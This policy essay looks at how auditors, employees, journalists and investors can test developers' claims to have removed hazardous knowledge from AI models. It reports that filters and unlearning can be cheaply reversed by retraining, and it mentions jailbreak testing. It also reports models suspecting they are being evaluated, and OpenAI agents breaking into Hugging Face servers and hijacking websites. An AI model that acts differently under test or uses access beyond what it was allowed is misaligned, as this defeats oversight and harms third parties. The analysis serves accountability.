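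The result also depends on which texts the examiner uses to retrain the model. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), one set of texts brought back nearly everything a model had supposedly forgotten, while another, equally plausible set had a much weaker effect. A single failed attempt to recover knowledge is therefore weak evidence that it is gone. An examiner who wants to reassure the public has to try many approaches and report all of them.

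Newer methods may do better than those of 2024. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) presents a method for removing knowledge from models. In three small models, the removed knowledge did not return after further training on unrelated material. This is useful because developers often train models further for innocent reasons. But Deeb and Roger used a harder test, in which they retrained models on facts from the same collection as the removed ones.

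### Auditing the change itself

Two studies from 2026 looked for evidence of deletion by comparing the model before and after unlearning, without retraining it. Their methods were designed for people who ask a company to delete their data, and neither study tested hazardous knowledge.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, looked at the model's internal activity while it read a text. They trained a simple classifier to tell from this activity whether the text belonged to the set that the model should have forgotten. With all the major unlearning methods they tried, it often could, even when the usual scores suggested success. They then divided up the information:

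Information in the original model = removed information + shared information

Information in the unlearned model = shared information + new information

Goel and colleagues call the information that the original and unlearned models share residual knowledge. Whether a text belongs to the deleted set is a yes-or-no question, so a model can hold at most one bit about it. If the original model holds 0.9 bits and shares 0.6 of them with the unlearned model, for example, then unlearning removed 0.3 bits. Models with more residual knowledge were more vulnerable to known attacks that reconstruct the deleted data.

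Goel and colleagues suggest that residual knowledge close to zero might serve as a certificate. This is risky because their method gives only a lower bound on what remains, so a low reading may mean only that the classifier was too simple to find the rest. Identifying a text as part of the forbidden set is also different from knowing what it says. A classifier might separate two sets of texts by topic alone, so an examiner would need a comparison with a model that never trained on either.

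Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, asked what evidence a company could offer to a person whose data it claims to have deleted. Their measure compares how probable the original and the changed model find the same answer:

G = average over the words of the answer of [log p(original model) − log p(changed model)]

If the original model gives each word a probability of 50 percent and the changed one gives it 5 percent, G is log 10, or about 2.3. For data that the company kept, G should be close to zero. A method passes if G reliably separates the deleted data from the rest.

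Eight of eleven unlearning methods passed this test in the researchers' main comparison. None of the eight also met the other three requirements: forgetting the data, keeping the model's other abilities, and not revealing to outsiders which data the company had deleted. Several of the eight damaged the model's performance on data it was supposed to keep.

Passing is weaker evidence than the word "auditable" suggests. G shows that the model's behaviour has changed, but not that the knowledge is gone, because a model that has only learned to avoid an answer will also give it a low probability. RMU was among the eight that passed, yet Deeb and Roger had recovered most of the knowledge it was supposed to remove.

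Tiwary and colleagues' own remedy illustrates the danger. It first widens the gap G where a method has left it too small. When a user asks a question, the original model drafts the reply, and the system rejects drafts that the audit would flag. This system did well on all the privacy measures but still fell short in preserving other abilities. It also requires the company to keep the original model, with all its knowledge, and use it for every reply. That might satisfy a person who does not want a chatbot to discuss her, but it would be a poor safeguard for weapons knowledge, because a thief who copied the original model would have all of that knowledge.

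### Evo 2, a genome model trained without certain viruses

A developer who filters the training data is claiming that certain material never went into the model, so there is no earlier version to compare. Outsiders have come closest to checking such a claim about hazardous biology in a study of Evo 2, a model that learns from genetic sequences much as a language model learns from text. Its developers left certain viral sequences out of the training data to reduce the risk of misuse, then released the weights. They reported that the model performed poorly on those viruses, as intended.

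Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well the exclusion worked. The team came from the data company Scale AI, Princeton University, the biosecurity group SecureBio and other organisations. They retrained the model on some of the excluded material, tested it on material they had kept out of the retraining, and compared its predictions with laboratory measurements. They also examined the model's internal activity without retraining it.

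In the easiest case, after less than an hour of retraining on one H100, a high-end AI chip, the model predicted a held-back group of sequences as well as it predicted harmless material from its original training. When the held-back group was only distantly related to the retraining material, the model improved little or not at all, even after much longer training. On another task, 28.9 hours of H100 time raised the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory results from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of a model whose developers had not excluded viruses. At $4 an hour, those 28.9 hours would cost about $116.

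These gains are mostly evidence of how easily the model can relearn. Related viruses have similar sequences, so the retraining could have taught the model about the held-back ones. Deeb and Roger's test avoided this problem by using unrelated facts. The examination without retraining is better evidence of what Evo 2 already contained. The researchers used a simple statistical method to read predictions from the model's internal activity, and these had a correlation of 0.159 with laboratory results. The same method worked much less well on an ordinary language model, so the method alone could not explain the result. Evo 2 had apparently learned relevant patterns from the sequences that its developers left in the training data.

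Wei and colleagues did not accuse the developers of including the data they said they had excluded. The model could have gained the knowledge without that data, just as a model trained without Spiderman might still draw him. They also cautioned that the abilities they found were modest and did not make the model a real-world threat. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in the results. They tested only one filtered model, and one of their measurements covered a single type of virus.

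### Protein models with and without filtering

Outsiders could not tell how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, because no unfiltered version existed. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training an unfiltered counterpart of the same size and design for each filtered model. The models learned from protein sequences, and the largest had three billion weights. The authors included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

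Filtering worked moderately well. It made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect was greater in larger models. On one task, making the unfiltered model larger considerably improved its predictions about viral proteins, but the filtered models gained only 36 percent as much (95 percent confidence interval 13 to 60). For other proteins, they gained 99 percent as much.

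The researchers then retrained the filtered models on the material they had left out, until each matched its unfiltered counterpart. Even in the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours of H100 time and cost $47 to $79. It used less than half a percent of the computing needed to train the original model. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that it would also cost about $50 to reverse the filtering in an earlier study of a text model with 6.9 billion weights, where filtering had withstood retraining much longer than unlearning usually does.

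The cost leaves out the work of finding and preparing the data. This matters little for protein models, since most of their data is public, but it could matter a great deal for a language model if the documents are secret or hard to collect. The cost also rose with the size of the model, so it could become an obstacle for much larger ones. The study is a limited guide to danger because the researchers trained each model only once and measured predictions about viral proteins, not anyone's ability to cause harm.

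A certificate for the filtered twins could truthfully state that the developer had left out all viral proteins and that the models performed worse on those proteins. Yet anyone with the weights, the data and $80 could undo the protection. If buyers or regulators take the certificate as a promise of safety, it needs to state how much it would cost to reverse the exclusion, as well as what was excluded.

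### What different kinds of access allow

Researchers testing Evo 2 could retrain it because its weights were public. Most of the strongest models are available only through a service that lets outsiders ask the model questions but not inspect its internals.

| Access | What a tester can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | That the model gives the knowledge when someone asks in a particular way | Whether an untried wording would work; whether a silent model still stores the answer |
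| Weights | That the model still stores the knowledge; what it costs to reinstall | Whether a different recovery test would succeed; which documents the developer left out |
| Weights from before and after unlearning | How the developer changed the model's behaviour and internal activity | Whether anything remains that the comparison cannot detect |
| Training records | Which documents the developer says it left out, and how it chose them | Whether the records are true; what the model worked out from the remaining documents |

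As with most product tests, the methods in the table can refute a claim that the model no longer has the knowledge, but no kind of access can prove it. One clear success with questions alone is enough to refute the claim, provided that the tester did not supply the answer in the question. Questions are especially weak as reassurance because recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this may be more common than the company believes. Such a model resembles a Volkswagen that recognised the emissions test, but recognising a test does not prove concealment, because the model may answer exactly as it would have anyway.

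Records and weights are most useful together. Records alone can be false, as Ranbaxy's were, and an examiner with only the weights cannot tell whether a filter failed or the developer never applied it. With both, an examiner could pick documents listed as excluded and check whether the model knows things found only in them. A developer unwilling to hand over its weights could still run recovery tests on its own computers, using material that the examiner chooses and keeps secret until the day of the test. The examiner would then have to trust that the developer had tested the right model. The same problem arose when Lumber Liquidators' supplier was allowed to make its samples during the visit.

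### Permission to look

Thomas Roche could buy a YubiKey and take it apart in his own laboratory, but a researcher who tests a model through an online service needs an account. Many developers' terms of use forbid attempts to get round their safeguards, and the company can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. In March 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish good-faith safety research.

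American law only partly protects independent researchers. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and because the policy was written for research on security flaws, it may not cover testing a model for hazardous chemistry knowledge. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt AI safety research from the law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own services rather than from that law.

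A bug bounty is a reward that a company offers to outsiders who report flaws, so testers have permission to look for them and are paid if they succeed. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would make its ChatGPT agent answer ten test questions on biology and chemistry. Entrants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Such a programme can find weak safeguards quickly, but it pays people for getting answers out of a model, not for showing that a model still stores knowledge it doesn't reveal. The confidentiality agreement could also let the company keep a successful entry from the public, much as MedSec feared that St. Jude would bury its findings.

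Permission is much less of a problem when a model's weights are public, but testers still have to decide how much to publish. Deeb and Roger recommend that researchers release the models and code behind new unlearning methods so that others can try to break them. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, filtered data and retraining code because these would help someone reverse a filter. Both positions are reasonable, but withholding these materials makes it harder for an independent team to repeat the measurement.

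### METR's reviews inside Anthropic

The best recent example of what internal access can add comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR has reviewed several risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The reviews cover how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and whether its models might act against their users' wishes. They did not test for hazardous knowledge, but they show how an outsider can compare a developer's public statements with its private evidence.

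The terms of access have varied. For a review published in October 2026, the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). In a later and much deeper assessment, METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

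In its public August report, Anthropic said its research had sped up by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate only slightly under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated from the private data that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

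The public statement was literally true and the numerical difference was tiny, but the difference mattered because Anthropic used a factor of two as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Readers of the public report could not have worked this out, because the doubt appeared only in the private one. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

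As a condition of access, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to tell readers that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them.

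An examiner looking for weapons knowledge would face the same difficulty more acutely, because the most convincing proof would be the hazardous answer itself. The examiner could avoid disclosing that answer by publishing only the test's design, the recovery rate and the cost. A second examiner with the same access could then repeat the test in private, much as the FDA and Bishop Fox checked other people's findings against the product itself.

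## What employees, journalists and investors could reveal about AI models

METR's reviewers needed Anthropic's permission to see its internal data, and the company decided how much of it they could publish. Employees who build and test a model see such data at work. Journalists and investors can start investigating without permission, although they have no access of their own to the data.

### What staff could know about a removal claim

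A developer that announces it has removed hazardous knowledge from a model is usually claiming that it applied a filter or an unlearning method, that later tests found little or none of that knowledge, and that the model on offer is the one it tested. Any of these claims can be false, and somebody at the company can know it.

| What went wrong | Who would probably know | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
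| The developer skipped the filter for part of the training data | Engineers who prepared the data | Logs of which files went through the filter |
| Some recovery tests brought the knowledge back, but the developer published only the others | Staff who ran the tests | A complete list of test runs |
| The developer released a different model from the one examined | Staff who prepare releases | Digital fingerprints of both sets of weights |
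| Knowledge remains that the developer's tests do not detect | Nobody | A better test |

Without planning to deceive anyone, a developer may add a late batch of data unfiltered because a deadline is close, and leave the published description unchanged. Even a filter that ran as described can miss many documents. If a collection held 50,000 hazardous documents (an invented figure) and the filter caught 98 percent of them, the model would still train on 1,000. The developer could truthfully say that it had filtered the data, and only the engineers who had measured the filter's performance would know about the remainder.

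Selective reporting is just as easy to miss from outside. A team might run 20 recovery tests, and the developer might report only the 18 that failed to recover the knowledge. The other two would refute the claim that the knowledge was removed, but readers of the published results wouldn't know about them.

A digital fingerprint is a short number calculated from a model's weights, and it changes if any weight changes. If the examined and released models had different fingerprints, that would prove the models were different. It would not show whether the difference mattered, because developers often adjust their models for harmless reasons.

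As with the timing flaw in Infineon's chips, employees cannot report residual knowledge that nobody in the company has noticed.

An employee's report is most useful to an examiner who also has access to the model's weights. If an engineer names the collection of training data that was not filtered, the examiner does not have to guess which facts to test.

### California's protection for AI staff

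California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, protects some employees of AI developers who report a danger or a breach of the law. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Staff who work only on much smaller models, such as the protein models that cost less than $80 to retrain, have to rely on other laws.

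AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines the "covered employee" who gets the new protection as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who runs recovery tests for weapons knowledge would probably qualify. An engineer who prepares training data might not, and the definition does not mention contractors. Employees outside the definition can still use California's general whistleblower law to report breaches of SB 53.

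A covered employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. This list does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon as one way this could happen. The transparency rules forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages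 it.

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) criticise SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic. This is a fair criticism of the law's first ground for protection, but the second ground matters more when a developer falsely claims to have removed hazardous knowledge from a model. Under the second ground, an engineer who knows that a filter never ran could report the misleading statement without having to prove that the model poses a catastrophic risk.

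Two exceptions narrow this route. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form, so a developer could argue that the knowledge left in its model was already available in a university library. The ban on false statements does not cover statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, so a company that trusted a weak test would probably not have broken the law, even if its model still held a lot of hazardous knowledge.

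Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the reporter monthly and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure channel and the duty to tell employees their rights, but her overall view is negative.

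The Attorney General must give the legislature and governor a yearly anonymised summary of these employees' reports, starting in January 2027. Until then, outsiders have little way of knowing whether anyone uses the law.

### Europe's reporting channel

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's AI Office has had formal powers to investigate these developers and enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

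People with a professional connection to a developer can send the office an anonymous report with supporting documents. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which officials can ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. Such a system could have helped Tyler Shultz and Dinesh Thakur, who used false names when they first wrote to American regulators about Theranos and Ranbaxy. The Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* explains that a researcher with no connection to the developer must use a separate form, which requires a name and contact details.

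Since the same date in August, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. Officials should tell whistleblowers what they have done within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The directive covers contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees, according to a guide by Koivula and Koch. It can also protect someone who goes public, for instance when there is an urgent public interest or a risk of retaliation. SB 53 offers no equivalent protection to a covered employee who talks to a journalist.

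The directive would give little protection to many of the people who build the leading models. Its safeguards apply to those whose contracts fall under EU law, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports staff who want to report concerns. A researcher in San Francisco can send an anonymous report to Brussels, but may have no European protection if their employer identifies them.

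The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and access to a model, so a good tip could lead to a recovery test on the actual weights. The AI Office has said it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". These may be enough to correct an honest mistake, but they would also warn a dishonest company. PIP, for example, answered the French regulator's questions for weeks with documents that named only the approved gel.

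### The proposed federal law

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer. If the employer retaliated, a worker could get the job back and receive twice the lost pay, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill covers any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the developer has broken no law and the danger falls short of SB 53's threshold.

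The bill went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced and was still there in June 2026, although 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Their amendment would also cover contractors. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower provisions.

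By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one, so the amendment was still a proposal (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Without it, an American employee who warns of a dangerous but legal model depends on a patchwork of state laws, most of which protect only reports of legal violations.

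### Few rewards, and a lot to lose

Healthcare employees, who can often claim part of the money the government recovers, exposed a much larger share of the frauds in their industry than employees in other industries did. SB 53 offers no such reward. It lets a court order the developer to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins a case, and the federal bill would provide double back pay, but both compensate employees for losses rather than reward them for reporting.

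In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, put nearly $2 million in shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The highest penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Even if the state paid whoever reported the violation 30 percent of that, the maximum share in federal fraud cases, the reward would be $300,000.

Two older American programmes might pay more. The SEC gives people who report securities violations 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The False Claims Act could apply if a developer used a false safety claim to sell a model to a federal agency. Both would require a false claim that misled investors or the government, so an employee who knew only that a free, downloadable model still contained weapons knowledge might receive nothing.

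### What happened when AI staff spoke out

OpenAI let Kokotajlo keep his shares after the press reported on its agreements. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns.

Several more disputes became public in 2026. In January, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week in February.

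In September an Anthropic whistleblower said that AI could "kill us all" by 2030. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those calling for a slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed such worries as "made up". In November *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between AI's power and human control over it.

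These warnings came from well-placed people, but most were predictions, which an inspector cannot check against logs. Cheung's evidence about Theranos was narrower and easier to confirm, because an official could look up how often a particular machine had failed. None of the episodes exposed a false claim that a developer had removed hazardous knowledge.

The case most relevant to outside testing is OpenAI's firing that autumn of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, two days after its president signed the White House accord on safety. Korbak had been a contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how a group of its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. He said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires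 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing what the three shared.

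Whatever the truth, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. The researchers feared that the company's statements had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An evaluator such as METR depends on staff to point out which records matter, so discouraging staff from speaking openly can also weaken outside evaluations. SB 53 offers no obvious help, because its list of protected recipients does not include private evaluators.

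### Secrecy agreements and small teams

Employees can make some reports despite confidentiality agreements. SB 53 bars developers from enforcing a contract that prevents covered employees from making a protected report, and SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to contact the SEC. But a departing employee who does not know this may obey an unenforceable agreement anyway, especially if valuable shares are at stake. Confidentiality agreements also protect real secrets, including details of weapons knowledge, so a law abolishing them would put those secrets at risk.

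Anonymous reporting protects employees less on small teams. If only six people knew that a recovery test had succeeded, and one of them reported it anonymously, the company would have only six suspects. SB 53 gives its strongest protection to specialists like these. Its burden of proof may deter a company from openly firing one of them, but it cannot stop colleagues from suspecting that person.

A regulator could hide its source by asking every large developer for the same records. If they all had to hand over their complete lists of recovery tests each year, a request that followed a tip would look routine. An employee would then only need to tell the regulator where the misleading entry was.

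Employees can also be wrong. A junior engineer may find unfiltered files without knowing that the company discarded them before training, or may mistake a model's plausible but incorrect answer for real expertise. Usually, someone with more access corrects such errors by checking the records, as CMS did at Theranos. Specific reports are therefore worth more than alarming ones, and they do less damage when mistaken because officials can dismiss them quickly.

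### What journalists have found so far

In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which had allowed romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said that these passages were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Questioning the chatbots could not have shown that the company had approved such answers in writing.

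NBC News ran its own tests and published the results that October. It used one prompt, which it did not publish, that was known to bypass the safeguards of some OpenAI models. Two open-weight models gave instructions for making weapons or causing mass harm in 243 of 250 attempts, while GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, refused every time. OpenAI replied that such requests violated its rules and that it was continually improving its models.

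NBC showed that training OpenAI's two open-weight models to refuse had not worked reliably. When OpenAI released the models, it said that it had also filtered some harmful data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of their training data. NBC's result did not show that this filter had failed, because a model can assemble a convincing answer from ordinary chemistry, and the answer may be wrong. To test the filter, NBC would have needed experts to judge whether the answers were correct and contained anything the filter should have excluded.

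Reporters also revealed several incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article written with two other advocates. In September, Reuters reported that the agents had hijacked a German-language website, and the New York Times reported incidents involving an Australian health service's site and American government sites. OpenAI had kept at least one of the incidents quiet for weeks before outside investigators found it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

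In these cases, reporters could get evidence from website owners, who had records of the break-ins and a reason to complain. Residual knowledge in a model leaves no trace on anyone else's computer until somebody uses it, so a journalist would need an insider, the model's weights, or a successful test to find it.

Leaked files would probably be the best evidence from these sources. An email ordering staff to skip a filter would show that the company's published claim to have used it was false and that the company knew. But a journalist might see only the most damaging message, and the team might have written later that it had run the filter after all. The journalist John Carreyrou compared the accounts of several former Theranos employees. Few people work on hazardous knowledge at any one AI developer, so a reporter may struggle to find even a second source.

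### When the evidence is itself dangerous

Publishing a model's hazardous answer would prove that the model still has the knowledge, but it would also spread information the developer claimed to have removed. Describing how the tester got the answer could be worse, since the same method might work for many other questions.

Even a bare announcement carries some risk, because people who want to misuse a model learn which one to try. A developer that runs its model as an online service can then block the answer. If the weights are public, the developer can't correct the copies people have already downloaded.

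Keeping a finding secret also does harm, because buyers would go on relying on a false claim and other developers might copy a method that does not work. The developer could privately deny the finding or leave it uncorrected.

A reporter or researcher could instead give the evidence to a third party with the expertise and legal permission to handle it, such as a government testing institute. The third party would repeat the test without publishing the questions or answers. Its public statement could give the model version, the claim, the date, the success rate and the cost. Specialists could judge whether the answers mattered by grading them alongside passages from public sources, without knowing which was which. If they rated the model's answers no higher than the public passages, the model would still contain the knowledge, but the finding would be much less alarming.

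The reporter would also want to prove when they had the evidence, in case the developer quietly changed the model afterward. A digital fingerprint can do this for a document as well as for a set of weights. The reporter publishes the fingerprint on the day of the discovery and later shows the file to the third party, which checks that it matches. Adding a long random string to the file before fingerprinting it stops others from using the fingerprint to test guesses about the file's contents.

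When checks are confidential, the public has to trust a verdict without seeing the evidence. The checker may also depend on the developer for access, or on a government that wants the industry to succeed. A second checker, chosen by someone else, would help. Some reporting laws already account for sensitive material. California, for example, exempts covered employees' reports under SB 53 from its public records law, so officials can receive a warning without having to release it to anyone who asks.

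### Which AI developers an investor could bet against

Short sellers need publicly traded shares, and more AI developers now have them. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for years. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic has filed to list its shares. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax trade in Hong Kong.

Once an AI developer sells shares to the public, it is liable for materially false statements in its filings, including those about safety. Lumber Liquidators admitted to a crime over such a statement about its flooring. If a developer's filing said that it had removed weapons knowledge from its models, and staff knew that tests had recovered that knowledge, investors could sue and the SEC could investigate. A vague statement that the company takes misuse seriously would be much harder to disprove.

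Investors have bet against AI developers. By mid-July, they had sold more than 185 million SpaceX shares short, according to *Short Sellers Are Having a Field Day Betting Against SpaceX* (Landymore, 2026). That was almost 29 percent of the shares available for trading, and short sellers had a paper profit of $3.88 billion, or about $21 a share, according to the Chinese news brief *SpaceX股价跌破发行价，做空比例飙升至29%* (DoNews, 2026). The brief attributes the bets to the company's losses of nearly $5 billion the year before and to the large number of shares that early investors would soon be free to sell, and does not mention safety.

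Most short selling is of this kind, and a large number of bets does not mean anyone has examined a model. No activist short seller is known to have published a report accusing a developer of leaving hazardous knowledge in a model the developer had called clean.

### Would the search pay?

An investor deciding whether to look for residual knowledge could start with a simple sum, ignoring the fee for borrowing the shares:

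Expected profit = chance of finding a defect × value of the shares sold short × fall in the price − cost of the search

Suppose a search costs $500,000 for experts and computing and has a one in ten chance of success (both figures are invented). SpaceX shares cost $131 on 16 July, so shorting a million of them would be a $131 million bet. The search would break even on average if a successful report lowered the price by 500,000 / (0.1 × 131,000,000), or about 3.8 percent. A bet ten times larger would need a fall of only 0.38 percent, but few activist short sellers could afford it, and ordinary price movements could easily exceed such a small fall.

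Testing is therefore affordable, at least for models with public weights, but it is unclear whether the developer's share price would fall. St. Jude's shares dropped by as much as 10 percent because investors feared a recall and lost sales. A developer accused of leaving hazardous knowledge in a model could often add another filter to its online service within days and keep its customers, most of whom bought the model to write software or answer emails. The effect on SpaceX's share price would also depend on how much investors cared about xAI compared with rockets and satellites.

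Shares in smaller developers can move a lot for other reasons. Zhipu's fell 23 percent on 17 July after a competitor, Moonshot, announced a powerful open-weight model, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Eastmoney's *港股AI大模型双雄重挫逾13% 卖空数据创阶段新高* (2026) reported that Zhipu and MiniMax both fell by more than 13 percent on 18 August, just after short selling in them had reached new highs. Investors in these companies evidently care a lot about competition. An investor hoping to profit from a bad model would probably do better to study whether customers were leaving it.

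Smaller companies that depend on one model and publish its weights would be the easiest for a short seller to test. But finding hazardous knowledge in the model would damage the company only if it had clearly promised that the knowledge was gone. Short sellers might therefore end up testing the more careful companies, which make such promises, and ignoring the rest.

Regulation could give investors a reason to pay for tests of AI models. The AI Act allows the Commission to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the European market. If residual knowledge could lead to that, or to the loss of a large government contract, proof of it would threaten the developer's revenue. Short sellers who paid for tests would then be helping to enforce the rules.

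They would also have the conflict of interest that MedSec had, since a frightening sample answer would alarm investors more than a recovery rate. Confidential checking would reduce the temptation to publish such an answer, because the short seller could place the bet first and then publish only a statement that the checker had confirmed. But checking would take time, and the share price could rise or the news could leak before it was finished.

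Whether a short seller can legally trade on evidence also depends on where it came from. Anyone may trade on the results of their own tests of a downloaded model, but trading on an employee's confidential tip about a failed recovery test could be illegal insider dealing for both the employee and the investor. An engineer who knows that a filter never ran is therefore safer telling a regulator than a hedge fund, even if the hedge fund would act sooner.

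## What accidents and misuse reports could reveal about AI models

Employees expose a defect only if they decide to report it, and investors only if they pay for the search. Harm can expose a defect that nobody was looking for, as it did with PIP's implants and the Boeing 737 MAX, but it is much less likely to expose hazardous knowledge in an AI model.

### How the conditions for products apply

Surgeons noticed the ruptures in PIP's breast implants because there were many of them. Chemical and biological attacks are so rare that an increase would be hard to distinguish from chance. If the world averaged one attack a year (an invented figure), about a quarter of years would still have two or more. A model that doubled the rate could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

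People would usually notice a successful attack, but not always a failed one. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, and the authorities learned what had happened only after arresting cult members in 1995. A user who gets a dangerous answer from a model and does nothing with it leaves even less to notice.

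The French regulator could compare PIP implants with other brands, though imperfectly. A fair comparison between AI models would require equally determined people to use each one. But someone planning an attack would presumably look for a model with weak safeguards, so a model with many recorded misuses might hold no more hazardous knowledge than its competitors.

Investigators also have to trace the harm to a particular model, which is harder than tracing a rupture to an implant. The only condition that has clearly improved is that new laws give developers a public body to report to, though the duty to report is narrow.

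### What the absence of attacks shows

Suppose that n people independently make a serious attempt at an attack with a model's help, and that each has a probability p of succeeding. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that would leave only a 5 percent chance of a record with no successes:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

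p ≈ 3/n

| Serious attempts, all unsuccessful | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent (the 3/n shortcut gives 30) |
| 100 | 3 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent |

Suppose a model has 500 million users and no known attack. Only serious attempts to make a weapon should count toward n, and almost all of those users are writing emails or software. If one user in 50 million makes a serious attempt, n is 10, and the record is compatible with a success rate of one in four, even if another 500 million people use the model to write emails. Using 500 million as n would give a misleading upper limit of 6 in a billion.

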